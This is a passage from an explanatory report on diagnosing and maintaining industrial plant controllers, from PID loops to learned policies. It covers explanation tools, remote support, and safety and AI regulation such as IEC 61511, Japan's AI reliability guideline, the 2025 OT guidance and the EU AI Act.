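| Equipment | Is the plant in the state that the screen shows? | See whether the valve is really at 57%, and walk along the pipes | Site staff |
| Feed | Has the material changed? | Sample the feed and check its density | Site staff and the laboratory |
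| Constraint settings | Has someone moved a limit or a target? | Go through the recent changes | Site staff for the limits; the developer for the reward |
| Software | Did the right version run on fresh data? | Compare version numbers and timestamps | Site staff in part, then the vendor |
| Model | Did it predict badly, or choose badly? | Rerun the decision from the stored inputs | Whoever has the training data, the weights and the developer's tools |

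Site staff would find the leak at the second check. They are likely to find most other faults early too, since Oil & Gas Journal cites several studies in which 40 to 80% of a plant's basic control loops could have worked significantly better. Faulty instruments are also common, and *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications*, in the same journal, lists them among the reasons plants turn off part or all of their advanced control.

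The constraint settings are easy to overlook because the plant's own people change them. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, describes a refinery that called him in because the optimiser on its catalytic cracker had been off for a long time. Operators had gradually narrowed the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until the software had almost nothing left to move. For example, if an operator has one bad night and narrows a column's reboiler flow limits from 40 and 60 tonnes an hour to 49 and 51, the controller acts like a fixed setpoint and looks broken. Boder calls overly narrow limits the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. Finding the fault at the refinery required a list of the current and earlier limits, and neither training data nor a vendor's tool would have helped.

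Site staff can't get at all of a learned policy's settings. The limits around the policy are ordinary numbers, but the developer fixed the value of steam in the reward. If the price of steam doubles, the policy will look wasteful even when it is working exactly as designed. Site staff can't find out the old price unless the developer has told them, and changing it normally means retraining the policy.

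Engineers sometimes have good reason to depart from this default order. If the odd behaviour began an hour after someone installed a new version, the engineer should start with the software. Reading the list of changed limits takes five minutes, so it can come before a walk around the plant. Switching the controller off is also a useful test. If the odd behaviour persists under the fallback, the cause is in the plant or its instruments. In the leak example, an operator running the vessel by hand would also need the valve at 57%. But the test requires a working fallback, which at a plant like Yokkaichi means an operator who can still run the valves.

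### Four kinds of controller on the same bench

The last check is where the types of controller differ most.

| Controller | What an engineer can read | How to explain last night's move | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop | Three tuning numbers | Calculate it from the logged readings | Retune the loop, often within an hour |
| Fuzzy rules | The rules and the boundaries of "low" and "high" | Work out which rules applied, and how strongly | Edit a rule or move a boundary |
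| MPC | The predicted response of each measurement to each move | See which limits the forecast was approaching | Test the process again and refit the model |
| Learned policy | The limits around it | Rerun it, with tools that estimate what drove the output | Train it again, usually at the developer |

People can read an MPC's model one response at a time. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015), by engineers from Honeywell and Saudi Aramco and a university colleague, recommends describing each response with three numbers: how far the measurement eventually moves, how long it takes to start moving, and how quickly it then gets there. Somebody who knows the column but not control theory can judge a claim like "One more tonne of steam raises the temperature by 2 degrees, starting after 8 minutes." More elaborate models predict better, but most users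 can't tell by looking at the numbers in them whether they make sense.

The parts of an MPC are easier to understand than the whole. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine with two steam pressures and two moisture readings. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its upper limit. Two separate loops would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second too wet. The MPC instead dries the first past its target, because that brings the second closer to its own. Some operators see at once what has happened, but to many the controller seems to have overreacted. This example has only two inputs. Oil & Gas Journal reports that a large MPC contains hundreds of response models, so diagnosing the controller can take days or even weeks.

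Before MPC, advanced control consisted of many small schemes, and if one failed, the ones below it still delivered much of the benefit. Control Global's *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?* describes MPC, by contrast, as a single flat controller that is either on or off and that operators rarely understand. A learned policy that moves 13 valves has the same drawback, unless its designers have split it into parts that people can switch off separately.

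The learned policy has none of the parts that MPC has. A controller for three air compressors, described below, has two layers of 128 neurons and a memory unit. With seven inputs, the two layers alone contain more than 17,000 weights, and no single weight corresponds to anything in a compressor room. Some researchers avoid this problem by using learning only to adjust something engineers can read. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, for example, describes a program that tunes the numbers in a plant's existing operating recipe and in its simple controllers. An engineer can read the resulting recipe, but it doesn't show the reason for each number.

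### What explanation tools can do so far

Researchers have built tools that estimate which inputs drove a learned controller's decision. A common one is SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a prize fairly among players. Suppose a policy sets the compressors to 50% when its inputs have average values, and has just set them to 90% when pressure is low and forecast demand is high. The policy would choose 70% if only the pressure were at its real value, and 60% if only the forecast were.

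- Pressure adds 20 points if it changes first (50 to 70) and 30 if it changes second (60 to 90), an average of 25.
- The forecast adds 10 points if it changes first (50 to 60) and 20 if it changes second (70 to 90), an average of 15.

The two shares add up to the 40 points to be explained.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied SHAP and two other methods to a controller for the compressed air at a tool factory. They trained it in a simulator fitted to two weeks of factory measurements and calculated a saving of about 4% for one representative day. The simplest of the three methods is also the most useful at a plant. They fixed the air pressure at several values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step, and recorded what the controller chose. The controller's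 output rose with demand and was higher at low pressure, with jumps where another compressor came on. Anyone who knows compressors can judge whether that is reasonable. The method requires only a copy of the controller that runs offline, not the weights or the training data.

Their other two methods ranked the inputs by importance, and both put pressure first in every setup. They disagreed in one of the three-compressor setups, where SHAP ranked one compressor's current load above the demand forecast. The second method, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, ranked the forecast higher. An engineer's explanation of the controller would therefore have depended on which method they used.

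Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on a controller that had barely begun training in that setup. SHAP ranked the load of the same compressor as the most important input, above even the pressure. They conclude that explanations are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. That is a problem for diagnosis, because engineers usually ask for an explanation when the policy has done something strange. The odd ranking could itself be a warning, but SHAP also ranked that load surprisingly high in the finished controller, so an engineer would need experience to tell which odd rankings indicate a fault.

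Asking such tools the right question also takes training, and Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, tried to remove that obstacle with language models. Their test process has two pumps and four connected water tanks, and the learned controller has to hold the levels of the two lower tanks. A user types a question in ordinary words. One language model picks a tool, others write and check any code it needs, and another puts the answer into words. The user can ask what would have happened with pump 1 at 2.5 volts, with more cautious control, or with a simple on-off controller. The system then simulates the alternative and compares it with what actually happened.

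In one of their examples, the controller briefly moves the level of a lower tank in the wrong direction, and the user asks why it didn't do the opposite. The simulation shows that the opposite move would have helped that tank but made the same problem worse in the other one, and the whole system would have followed its targets less closely. An operator at Yokkaichi who wondered about a strange valve move could use an answer like that.

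Kim and colleagues report that their system picked the right type of tool for about 97% of 90 test questions. That figure measures how well the system interprets questions. The researchers judged the quality of its explanations themselves, using examples. The system needs the policy network, the reward code and a process simulator. At most plants, the vendor would hold at least the first two.

Engineers have more information for diagnosing a controller when it is an MPC, because its goals and limits are explicit. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) describes a greenhouse that starts cooling at 22°C, although the limit is 25°C. A program looks up which limits were affecting the decision, then solves the MPC's problem again without the cooling. The forecast reaches 28°C a few steps later because of the afternoon sun, so the program reports the 25°C limit as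 the reason for cooling early. It also consults a diagram of how the process works and patterns in past data, and a language model turns the findings into sentences.

Naagarajan and colleagues' method scored 0.478 for correctness on the greenhouse, where 1 is best, against 0.311 for LIME, a widely used general explanation tool. On the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant, it scored 0.406. Leaving out any one of its sources of evidence lowered accuracy by 32 to 37% on the greenhouse, but changed the score by at most 4% on the chemical process, where removing the patterns from past data raised it slightly, to 0.415. Naagarajan and colleagues nonetheless call all the sources essential. They say that two or three days of adjustment for a particular plant raises the score to about 0.88, which would make that adjustment the most valuable part of the method.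 Experts rated the explanations between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 for clarity, accuracy and trust. The method needs access to the model predictive controller's limits and goals, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave learned black-box controllers to future work.

None of these results concerns finding a fault in a plant. For the leak, even a perfect SHAP analysis would show only that the valve closed because the level was falling. These tools explain a decision in terms of the readings, but finding a leak or a worn pump requires explaining the readings themselves. The tools belong at the sixth check. An engineer who starts with them may spend a day analyzing a controller that is responding reasonably to a broken pipe.

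### Controllers that wear out

Plants have had MPC since about 1980, so there is a long record of what happens to model-based controllers after the people who installed them leave. Oil & Gas Journal describes four typical paths:

- 25% fail within months.
- 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
- 25% go on delivering reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring.
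- 10% deliver growing benefits, with both.

It also puts the value that MPC typically still delivers after three years at half the original.

These figures may be unreliable, because the article argues for monitoring software and doesn't explain how the four groups were counted. The first two groups add up to 65%. Control Global also gives 65%, but as the share of advanced control projects that plants turn off in the second and third years if nobody maintains the models. The match could be independent confirmation, but it looks more like one estimate that changed as people repeated it. Oil & Gas Journal cites a Shell survey in which advanced control was running 86% of the time, and a study of ethylene plants that found 77%. Those averages are hard to reconcile with two-thirds of all controllers failing, unless they exclude controllers that plants had abandoned. It is safer to conclude that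 decline is common and that its rate depends on upkeep.

The causes are better established than the percentages. The feed changes, instruments and equipment get older, and a fouled heat exchanger can be enough to make the model wrong. The goal can also change. A controller tuned to maximize a unit's throughput may work badly in a weak market, when the priority is saving energy, because it then runs up against different limits.

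Plants also lack people who can maintain their controllers. According to Forbes and colleagues, the person who maintains an MPC and refits its models often isn't an expert. Few engineers understand both the process and the control theory, which makes plants more dependent on vendors. In Control Global's *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success*, a practitioner says that when the developer moves on and maintenance staff can't handle changes in the process, the MPC gets turned off. Emerson, which sells such software, says that companies often don't budget for its upkeep as they would for a pump. For soft sensors, too, *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) cites a survey in which the most pressing problem was keeping the models up to date, ahead of their accuracy. It argues that plant staff would usually prefer a slightly less accurate model that lasts.

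Operators often make the final decision about whether to use the controller. Forbes and colleagues describe some who turn the MPC off whenever they don't understand a move, perhaps for the rest of the shift, and others who leave everything to it and blame it for every problem. Boder mentions a simpler cause of trouble, which is that an operator who was on leave during the training comes back to a controller nobody has explained. At Saudi Aramco, plants where operators attended basic MPC training and talked regularly with the engineers used their controllers noticeably more.

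Refitting a model usually takes a step test, in which engineers move the inputs by small amounts and record how the process responds. The test disturbs production and gives operators extra work. At one Aramco refinery, software moved seven inputs at once for about four days, much less time than the original test took. Researchers want to automate more of this work. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes software that detects a loss of performance, adjusts the controller first, and refits the model only if that isn't enough.

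An automatic repair of this kind could permanently hide the leak, just as retraining could hide a drifting meter at Google's data centers. After a refit, 57% would become the model's normal valve position for 100 tonnes an hour. The software would have started at the sixth check and skipped the first three. Forbes and colleagues insist that an engineer find out what changed in the process before accepting a changed model, because otherwise nobody can support the controller.

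*Maintaining MPC Benefits for Years*, a 2010 conference abstract, argues that vendors and customers can preserve and even increase an MPC's benefits by maintaining it together. Vendors have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the 10% on Oil & Gas Journal's best path are also evidence that decline isn't inevitable.

### When the experts belong to the previous owner

A plant can quickly lose its experts when its ownership changes, as happened after the cement makers Lafarge and Holcim merged in 2015. Each group had its own expert system for running mills and kilns, LUCIE at Lafarge and MILLMASTER at Holcim. Specialists at the groups' technology centers supported the software and visited the plants regularly to keep it working well. Schmidt and Geibel report that many plants had to switch these systems off when they left the group after the merger.

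The plants hadn't changed, and the software's rules were presumably as good as before. Schmidt and Geibel don't say whether the obstacle was the licence or the support. Either obstacle would have been enough, since fuzzy rules need adjusting as the equipment wears.

The new owners then asked several suppliers for software that performed as well, was easier to handle from the site, and didn't need regular maintenance by outsiders. CRH, which had bought plants in Germany, gave the contract for all their ball mills to KIMA, the company of Schmidt and Geibel. At Karsdorf, a former Lafarge plant near Leipzig, KIMA fitted six cement mills and promised either 5 to 8% more production or 4 to 6% less energy per tonne. Citing the plant's performance engineer, KIMA says that it met the targets and that the operators accepted the system.

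KIMA's product is also called MILLMASTER, because Holcim and KIMA developed the software separately after an earlier joint project. One mill needs at most five days of work on site, and KIMA's engineers do the rest over a remote connection. The plants may therefore still depend on a specialist, though one who connects remotely instead of visiting. That could still be an improvement, because a plant can choose its supplier and keep the contract when its owner changes. Schmidt and Geibel don't report how often KIMA has had to adjust the Karsdorf mills since.

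A learned controller would be harder to transfer in such a sale than a cement plant's rules, which the buyer could at least ask to have printed out. The buyer would need the weights, the training data, the simulator, the reward and somebody who can use them. The Yokkaichi column is a reassuring case, because it changed hands during its trial and the project continued. An outside supplier had built the controller, so the knowledge didn't stay behind with the seller. If Google sold one of its data centers, the buyer would presumably have to do without the networks in Google's cloud.

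### One center, many plants

The obvious response to a shortage of experts is to share them among sites. Saudi Aramco had more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities when Forbes and colleagues wrote. Engineers at each site checked daily or weekly whether the controllers were on and which valves had reached their limits. A small central group of experienced engineers examined the models every month or quarter and reported to management. In this arrangement, site engineers do the first four checks and the central group does the hard part of the sixth.

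A remote center can cover many sites with a few control experts. Suppose that each of 20 sites needs an expert 5% of the time, at unrelated moments. Giving every site its own expert would take 20 people, who would have little specialist work to do. Two experts at a center would be enough 92% of the time, and three would be enough 98% of the time. But the sites' needs are not always unrelated. A cold front, a bad software update or a failed network can hit many sites on the same day, and then three experts are far too few.

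Industrial gas producers such as Air Liquide and Linde run whole plants remotely. They make oxygen and nitrogen by liquefying air and then distilling it. Because the plants are similar and all use air as their raw material, operators in one center can look after many of them, and the third check, the feed, rarely matters. Air Liquide opened a center near Lyon in 2017 to run about 20 of its French sites.

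A center that runs several similar plants can compare them with one another. In the leak example, an engineer at the site can compare the vessel only with its own past. A center with ten similar vessels can divide each one's valve opening by its feed. If nine of the ratios stay near 0.60 while one falls to 0.57, an engineer there can see that something has happened to that vessel without knowing how it usually behaves. The comparison cancels out weather and season if they affect all ten vessels alike, but it also hides any flaw that all the plants share. For example, it would not reveal that the same learned policy was wasting steam at every plant.

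Someone still has to visit the site, because the center can establish that 5 tonnes an hour are missing but not whether they are leaking onto the floor, going down a drain or only appear to be missing because a meter is badly calibrated. If the nearest technician is two hours away, a real leak will have released 10 tonnes by the time anyone sees the pipe. At a staffed plant, an operator on a routine round might have smelled or heard the leak before any calculation showed it. People at a remote center also never learn what a particular pump normally sounds like. Over the years, the company may learn a great deal about its type of plant but little about each individual plant, and the logs won't make up for that.

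Remote support also depends on a network, so the plant needs a fallback that works when the connection is down and interlocks that don't rely on the connection at all. The plant has to defend every connection through which a vendor can repair a controller, and Forbes and colleagues complained in 2015 that protection against cyberattacks was making controllers' data harder to reach.

The distance of a remote expert is less of a drawback for a plant that has no expert nearby. In *Internet and Fuzzy Based Control System for Rotary Kiln*, Zermane and Mouss designed a fuzzy controller for an Algerian cement plant with Internet access, so that a specialist could diagnose alarms remotely. Visas and flights for visiting experts were hard to arrange. Without remote diagnosis, the kiln at such a plant stays stopped until an expert can visit. Interlocks, such as a 65°C limit on bearing temperature,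 protect the kiln in the meantime.

Vendors increasingly sell support services along with the controller. Yokogawa offers customers of its learned controllers a consulting service that starts with choosing the problem and covers safety, maintenance and operation. This suits a plant with no specialists of its own, but it leaves the supplier to judge its own product when something goes wrong. The plant can protect itself to some extent by asking in the contract for the stored inputs and version number of every decision, a copy of the controller to probe offline as Bezold and colleagues did, and the right to take the weights and the simulator to another supplier. None of this needs a machine-learning expert on site. The engineer who probes the copy only has to know how the plant should behave, but a plant that has moved everyone who knows this to a remote center, or let them retire, can't use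 the copy.

Some companies now offer software for the earlier checks. In September 2026 ControlRooms, an American firm, launched a set of AI agents that learn how thousands of a plant's measurements normally move together and flag departures before the alarms sound. According to the press release, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the firm's software runs at more than 30 plants. The release gives no rates of missed faults or false warnings. In principle, learning normal patterns suits the leak well, because 57% at a feed of 100 tonnes an hour breaks a pattern even though each number is normal on its own. One of the agents also takes voice notes from operators, which could record some of the noises and smells that logs leave out, though a plant run from a distant center may have nobody on site to make the notes.

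## What official guidance asks for when AI controls a plant

A plant can negotiate with its vendor for logs, an off switch and a copy of the controller, or hope that official rules require the vendor to provide them. Most such rules grew out of accident prevention. They build on the principle, older than learned controllers, that a plant's safety equipment should not depend on its control equipment.

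### Control on one side, safety on the other

IEC 61511, an international standard first published in 2003, turns that principle into requirements for refineries, chemical works and similar plants. It covers safety systems, such as the interlock that shuts off the inflow when the drum reaches 90%. A company may run the drum with any controller, even one not built to the standard, as long as the safety system is independent enough to work when the controller fails. Engineers need a special justification for letting one level gauge feed both the controller and the safety system.

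The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that seldom has to act fails between once in 10 and once in 100 of the times it is needed, and a similar SIL 2 function fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000. If ordinary control lets the drum reach 90% once in ten years and the interlock fails one time in 200, the drum overflows once in 2,000 years on average.

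Because of this separation, ENEOS Materials could let a learned controller operate two valves at Yokkaichi without proving that it would never make a dangerous move. But the same interlock protects less well if the controller triggers it more often. If a learned controller let the drum reach 90% once a year, the drum would overflow once in 200 years. IEC 61511 partly allows for this by barring engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). It also requires plants to record how often their safety functions act.

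The larger gap is that a controller can run the plant badly without ever reaching a limit. It can waste steam, spoil the product or compensate for a leak while the drum level stays at 50%, so the interlock at 90% never acts.

### Japan's levels for learned software

Japan's economy and health ministries and its Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) have written guidance specifically for learned software in plants. Their Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published it in 2021 as *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*. Managers from both Yokkaichi partners sat on the committee.

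The plant owner estimates the worst harm that a wrong output could cause and considers how far a person stands between the software and the plant. Together these give a level for "risk avoidance":

| Worst result of a wrong output | Software acts directly | A person confirms its decisions | Software only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
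| Injury needing medical care, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller direct damage | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, if people could easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full assessment determines the SIL that the plant's safety systems need and how much of that requirement the learned software must meet. If the software's share is SIL 1, it gets level 1, the highest. The Liaison Council does "not allow ML components to be assigned SIL 2 or higher", so an owner whose assessment gives the software SIL 2 has to redesign the system. Adding a rule-based monitor that can overrule the software lowers its level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. The scale comes from the first edition of a guideline for all industries by AIST, a national research institute. The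 third edition, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), has no legal force.

At the time of the 2021 guideline, the Yokkaichi software was a "reference system" whose suggestions operators could ignore, so the right-hand column applied. Ten months later it began moving the valves itself, so the left-hand column now applies. If a wrong move could injure someone badly enough to need a doctor, the software needs a full assessment instead of level 0.2.

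Interlocks can remove this difference. An owner who can show that independent safety systems are reliable may count them when estimating the harm. If they rule out injury and significant damage, the software gets level 0, the lowest safety level, even when nobody checks its moves. The owner may also leave out indirect losses, such as profits lost to wasted product. A controller that runs the plant badly within the interlocks' limits can therefore qualify for level 0. That level still calls for standard quality control, but the gap in IEC 61511 remains.

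A separate performance scale covers poor operation. A project scores 0 if it is still looking for a target, 1 if the vendor tries to meet a target, and 2 if the vendor must meet it. The owner and vendor choose the target. At Yokkaichi it was "more energy-saving operation than before". A controller could meet that target while making moves that no operator can explain.

The higher of the two levels determines how strictly the developers must check their data and model. For software that chooses operating conditions, the council wants them to verify the simulator, include disturbances such as weather, and test the program before it starts work, even if it uses reinforcement learning. It also tells them to update the model after any change to equipment or procedures. Yokogawa's claim that the same Yokkaichi model could stay in use after the plant modified its equipment seems to conflict with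 that advice.

### Owner, vendor and a pipe wall

The owner specifies its needs as levels, and the vendor builds the software to meet the requirements for those levels. In return, the vendor no longer has to defend each method to the owner. If a regulator asks whether the software complies, the owner has to answer.

On the owner's side, the staff who look after the DCS set the requirements and supply data. Operators and maintenance engineers review whether the system does what they need. Reviewers don't have to have read the guideline. This is reasonable for a busy shift crew, but it limits them to judging results. The council also suggests that quality assurance may need staff independent of the developers.

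FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* mentions seven worked examples from real projects, including software that uses process data to estimate how much corrosion has thinned a pipe. The software is meant to catch rapid corrosion between inspections and avoid needless inspections. Maintenance engineers look at the estimate and other sensor data, then decide whether to measure the pipe. Anyone who doubts the estimate can check it with a gauge. A valve move can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what the process would have done if the valve had stayed put.

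The guideline is advisory. FDMA's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), the notice that sent the revised edition to local fire authorities, cites a law on giving advice. NITE (2022), Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, drafted a way to use the guideline when evaluating new safety technology. For technology without trial data from a real site, applicants would fill in the guideline's record form themselves, and NITE would use it to check reliability. Where such data exist, NITE would in principle leave the performance of commercial AI software to its maker.

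### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means computer systems that monitor or move physical equipment, including a plant's DCS. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. BP, which owned the Texas City refinery when it exploded in 2005, was among the contributors. Much of the advice concerns cyberattacks, but some of it deals directly with operators.

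The agencies warn that "heavy reliance on AI may cause OT personnel to lose manual skills" that a plant needs when the AI fails. They recommend training, including practice in checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or "human senses". They don't suggest how often people should practise manual control.

The agencies advise companies to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Google, Yokkaichi and Kawasaki all run this kind of control. The agencies add that involving people keeps them trained for emergencies. This is plausible if people have to think about each decision, but many of the students in Manzey's experiments accepted wrong advice.

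The agencies want "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" operation, and thresholds, set in advance, for when to leave AI control. Google's hard-coded rules would meet the first request, as would manual operation at Yokkaichi, even if nobody on shift had run the valves by hand for years.

Their advice on vendors is the most specific. A company should negotiate contracts that require:

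- explicit details of the AI features in a product, and a list of its software components
- a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, "with control given to the operator".

It should also ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. In much of the document, "operator" means the company that runs the infrastructure, so the clause on switching off the AI may give that company power over its vendor but leave unclear whether a worker on the night shift can stop the AI before calling anyone.

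In their voluntary 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners are firmest about safety functions, saying that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". LLMs (large language models), the technology behind chatbots, can invent plausible falsehoods. The agencies are less firm about other kinds of AI, including a learned valve controller, saying that AI "may not be reliable enough to independently make critical decisions". Japan's council would let learned software carry a safety function at SIL 1 after a full assessment.

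### When the EU counts a controller as high-risk

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but its heavier duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as the early fuzzy kiln controllers, fall outside its definition of AI. Whether a learned controller is high-risk depends mostly on whether it is a "safety component", meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

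One route into the high-risk category is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include chemical works, cement plants or oil refineries. Evonik's dashboard in Marl and Antwerp is therefore not high-risk by this route, and a European copy of the Yokkaichi or Kawasaki controllers would not be either.

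A data center or a heating network could be on the list. But the preamble to the Act describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers. Software that runs the cooling to save electricity probably doesn't fit that description.

An AI system can also be high-risk under product law. This applies if the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by certain EU laws, such as those on machinery and pressure equipment, and if an outside body must assess that product. A learned program sold to shut off the feed to a pressure vessel at a dangerous pressure would probably qualify, but the same algorithm sold to hold the vessel's level and save steam usually would not.

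The definition is hardest to apply to a controller that has no safety purpose but whose failure could overfill a vessel. Read literally, the second half of the definition seems to include it. An engineer used to IEC 61511 would say that an independent interlock stops the overfilling, so the controller's failure alone endangers nobody. That is the better reading where the interlock exists and works, but Toledo relied on people to prevent an overflow, and the second high-level alarm at Texas City was broken. A company that wants to keep its controller out of the high-risk category therefore needs good evidence that its interlocks exist and work.

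The duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for products. Under the Act as adopted, a system already in service when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Whether retraining counts as such a change will matter to any plant that updates its model every few months.

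### Diagnosis and operators' understanding

None of these documents requires a site to be able to diagnose its own controller, or anyone to test whether operators understand it.

| Document | Finding out why the controller acted | What operators must know |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Concerns the safety system only | Training must make sure that operators understand the safety functions in their area |
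| Japanese guideline | No requirement that the site can do it | Leaves out staff procedures and manuals |
| 2025 guidance | Advises logging inputs and outputs, and using explainable models where possible | Advises training, without a test |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | The provider investigates when the system poses a risk; the user keeps logs | Overseers need competence, training and the authority to step in |

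For software that warns of faults, the Japanese ministries' Liaison Council decided not to rule out correlations that nobody can explain, on the premise that an agreement between user and vendor ensures safety. Some people had argued that a warning is useless unless engineers can explain its cause. The council's rule is sensible for warnings, which a person can investigate before acting, but it would be weaker for a controller that moves a valve before anyone can investigate.

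The agencies that issued the 2025 guidance call it "an open question" whether explanation tools are adequate for plants. In the EU, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it. Someone who can interpret an output may still be unable to trace its cause, and most plant controllers will not be classed as high-risk.

IEC 61511 also requires plants to test their interlocks at set intervals, since an interlock that seldom acts can fail without anyone noticing. An operator who has to take over two valves after an AI has controlled them directly for four years is also a seldom-used safeguard, but no document sets an interval for testing whether the operator can still do it.
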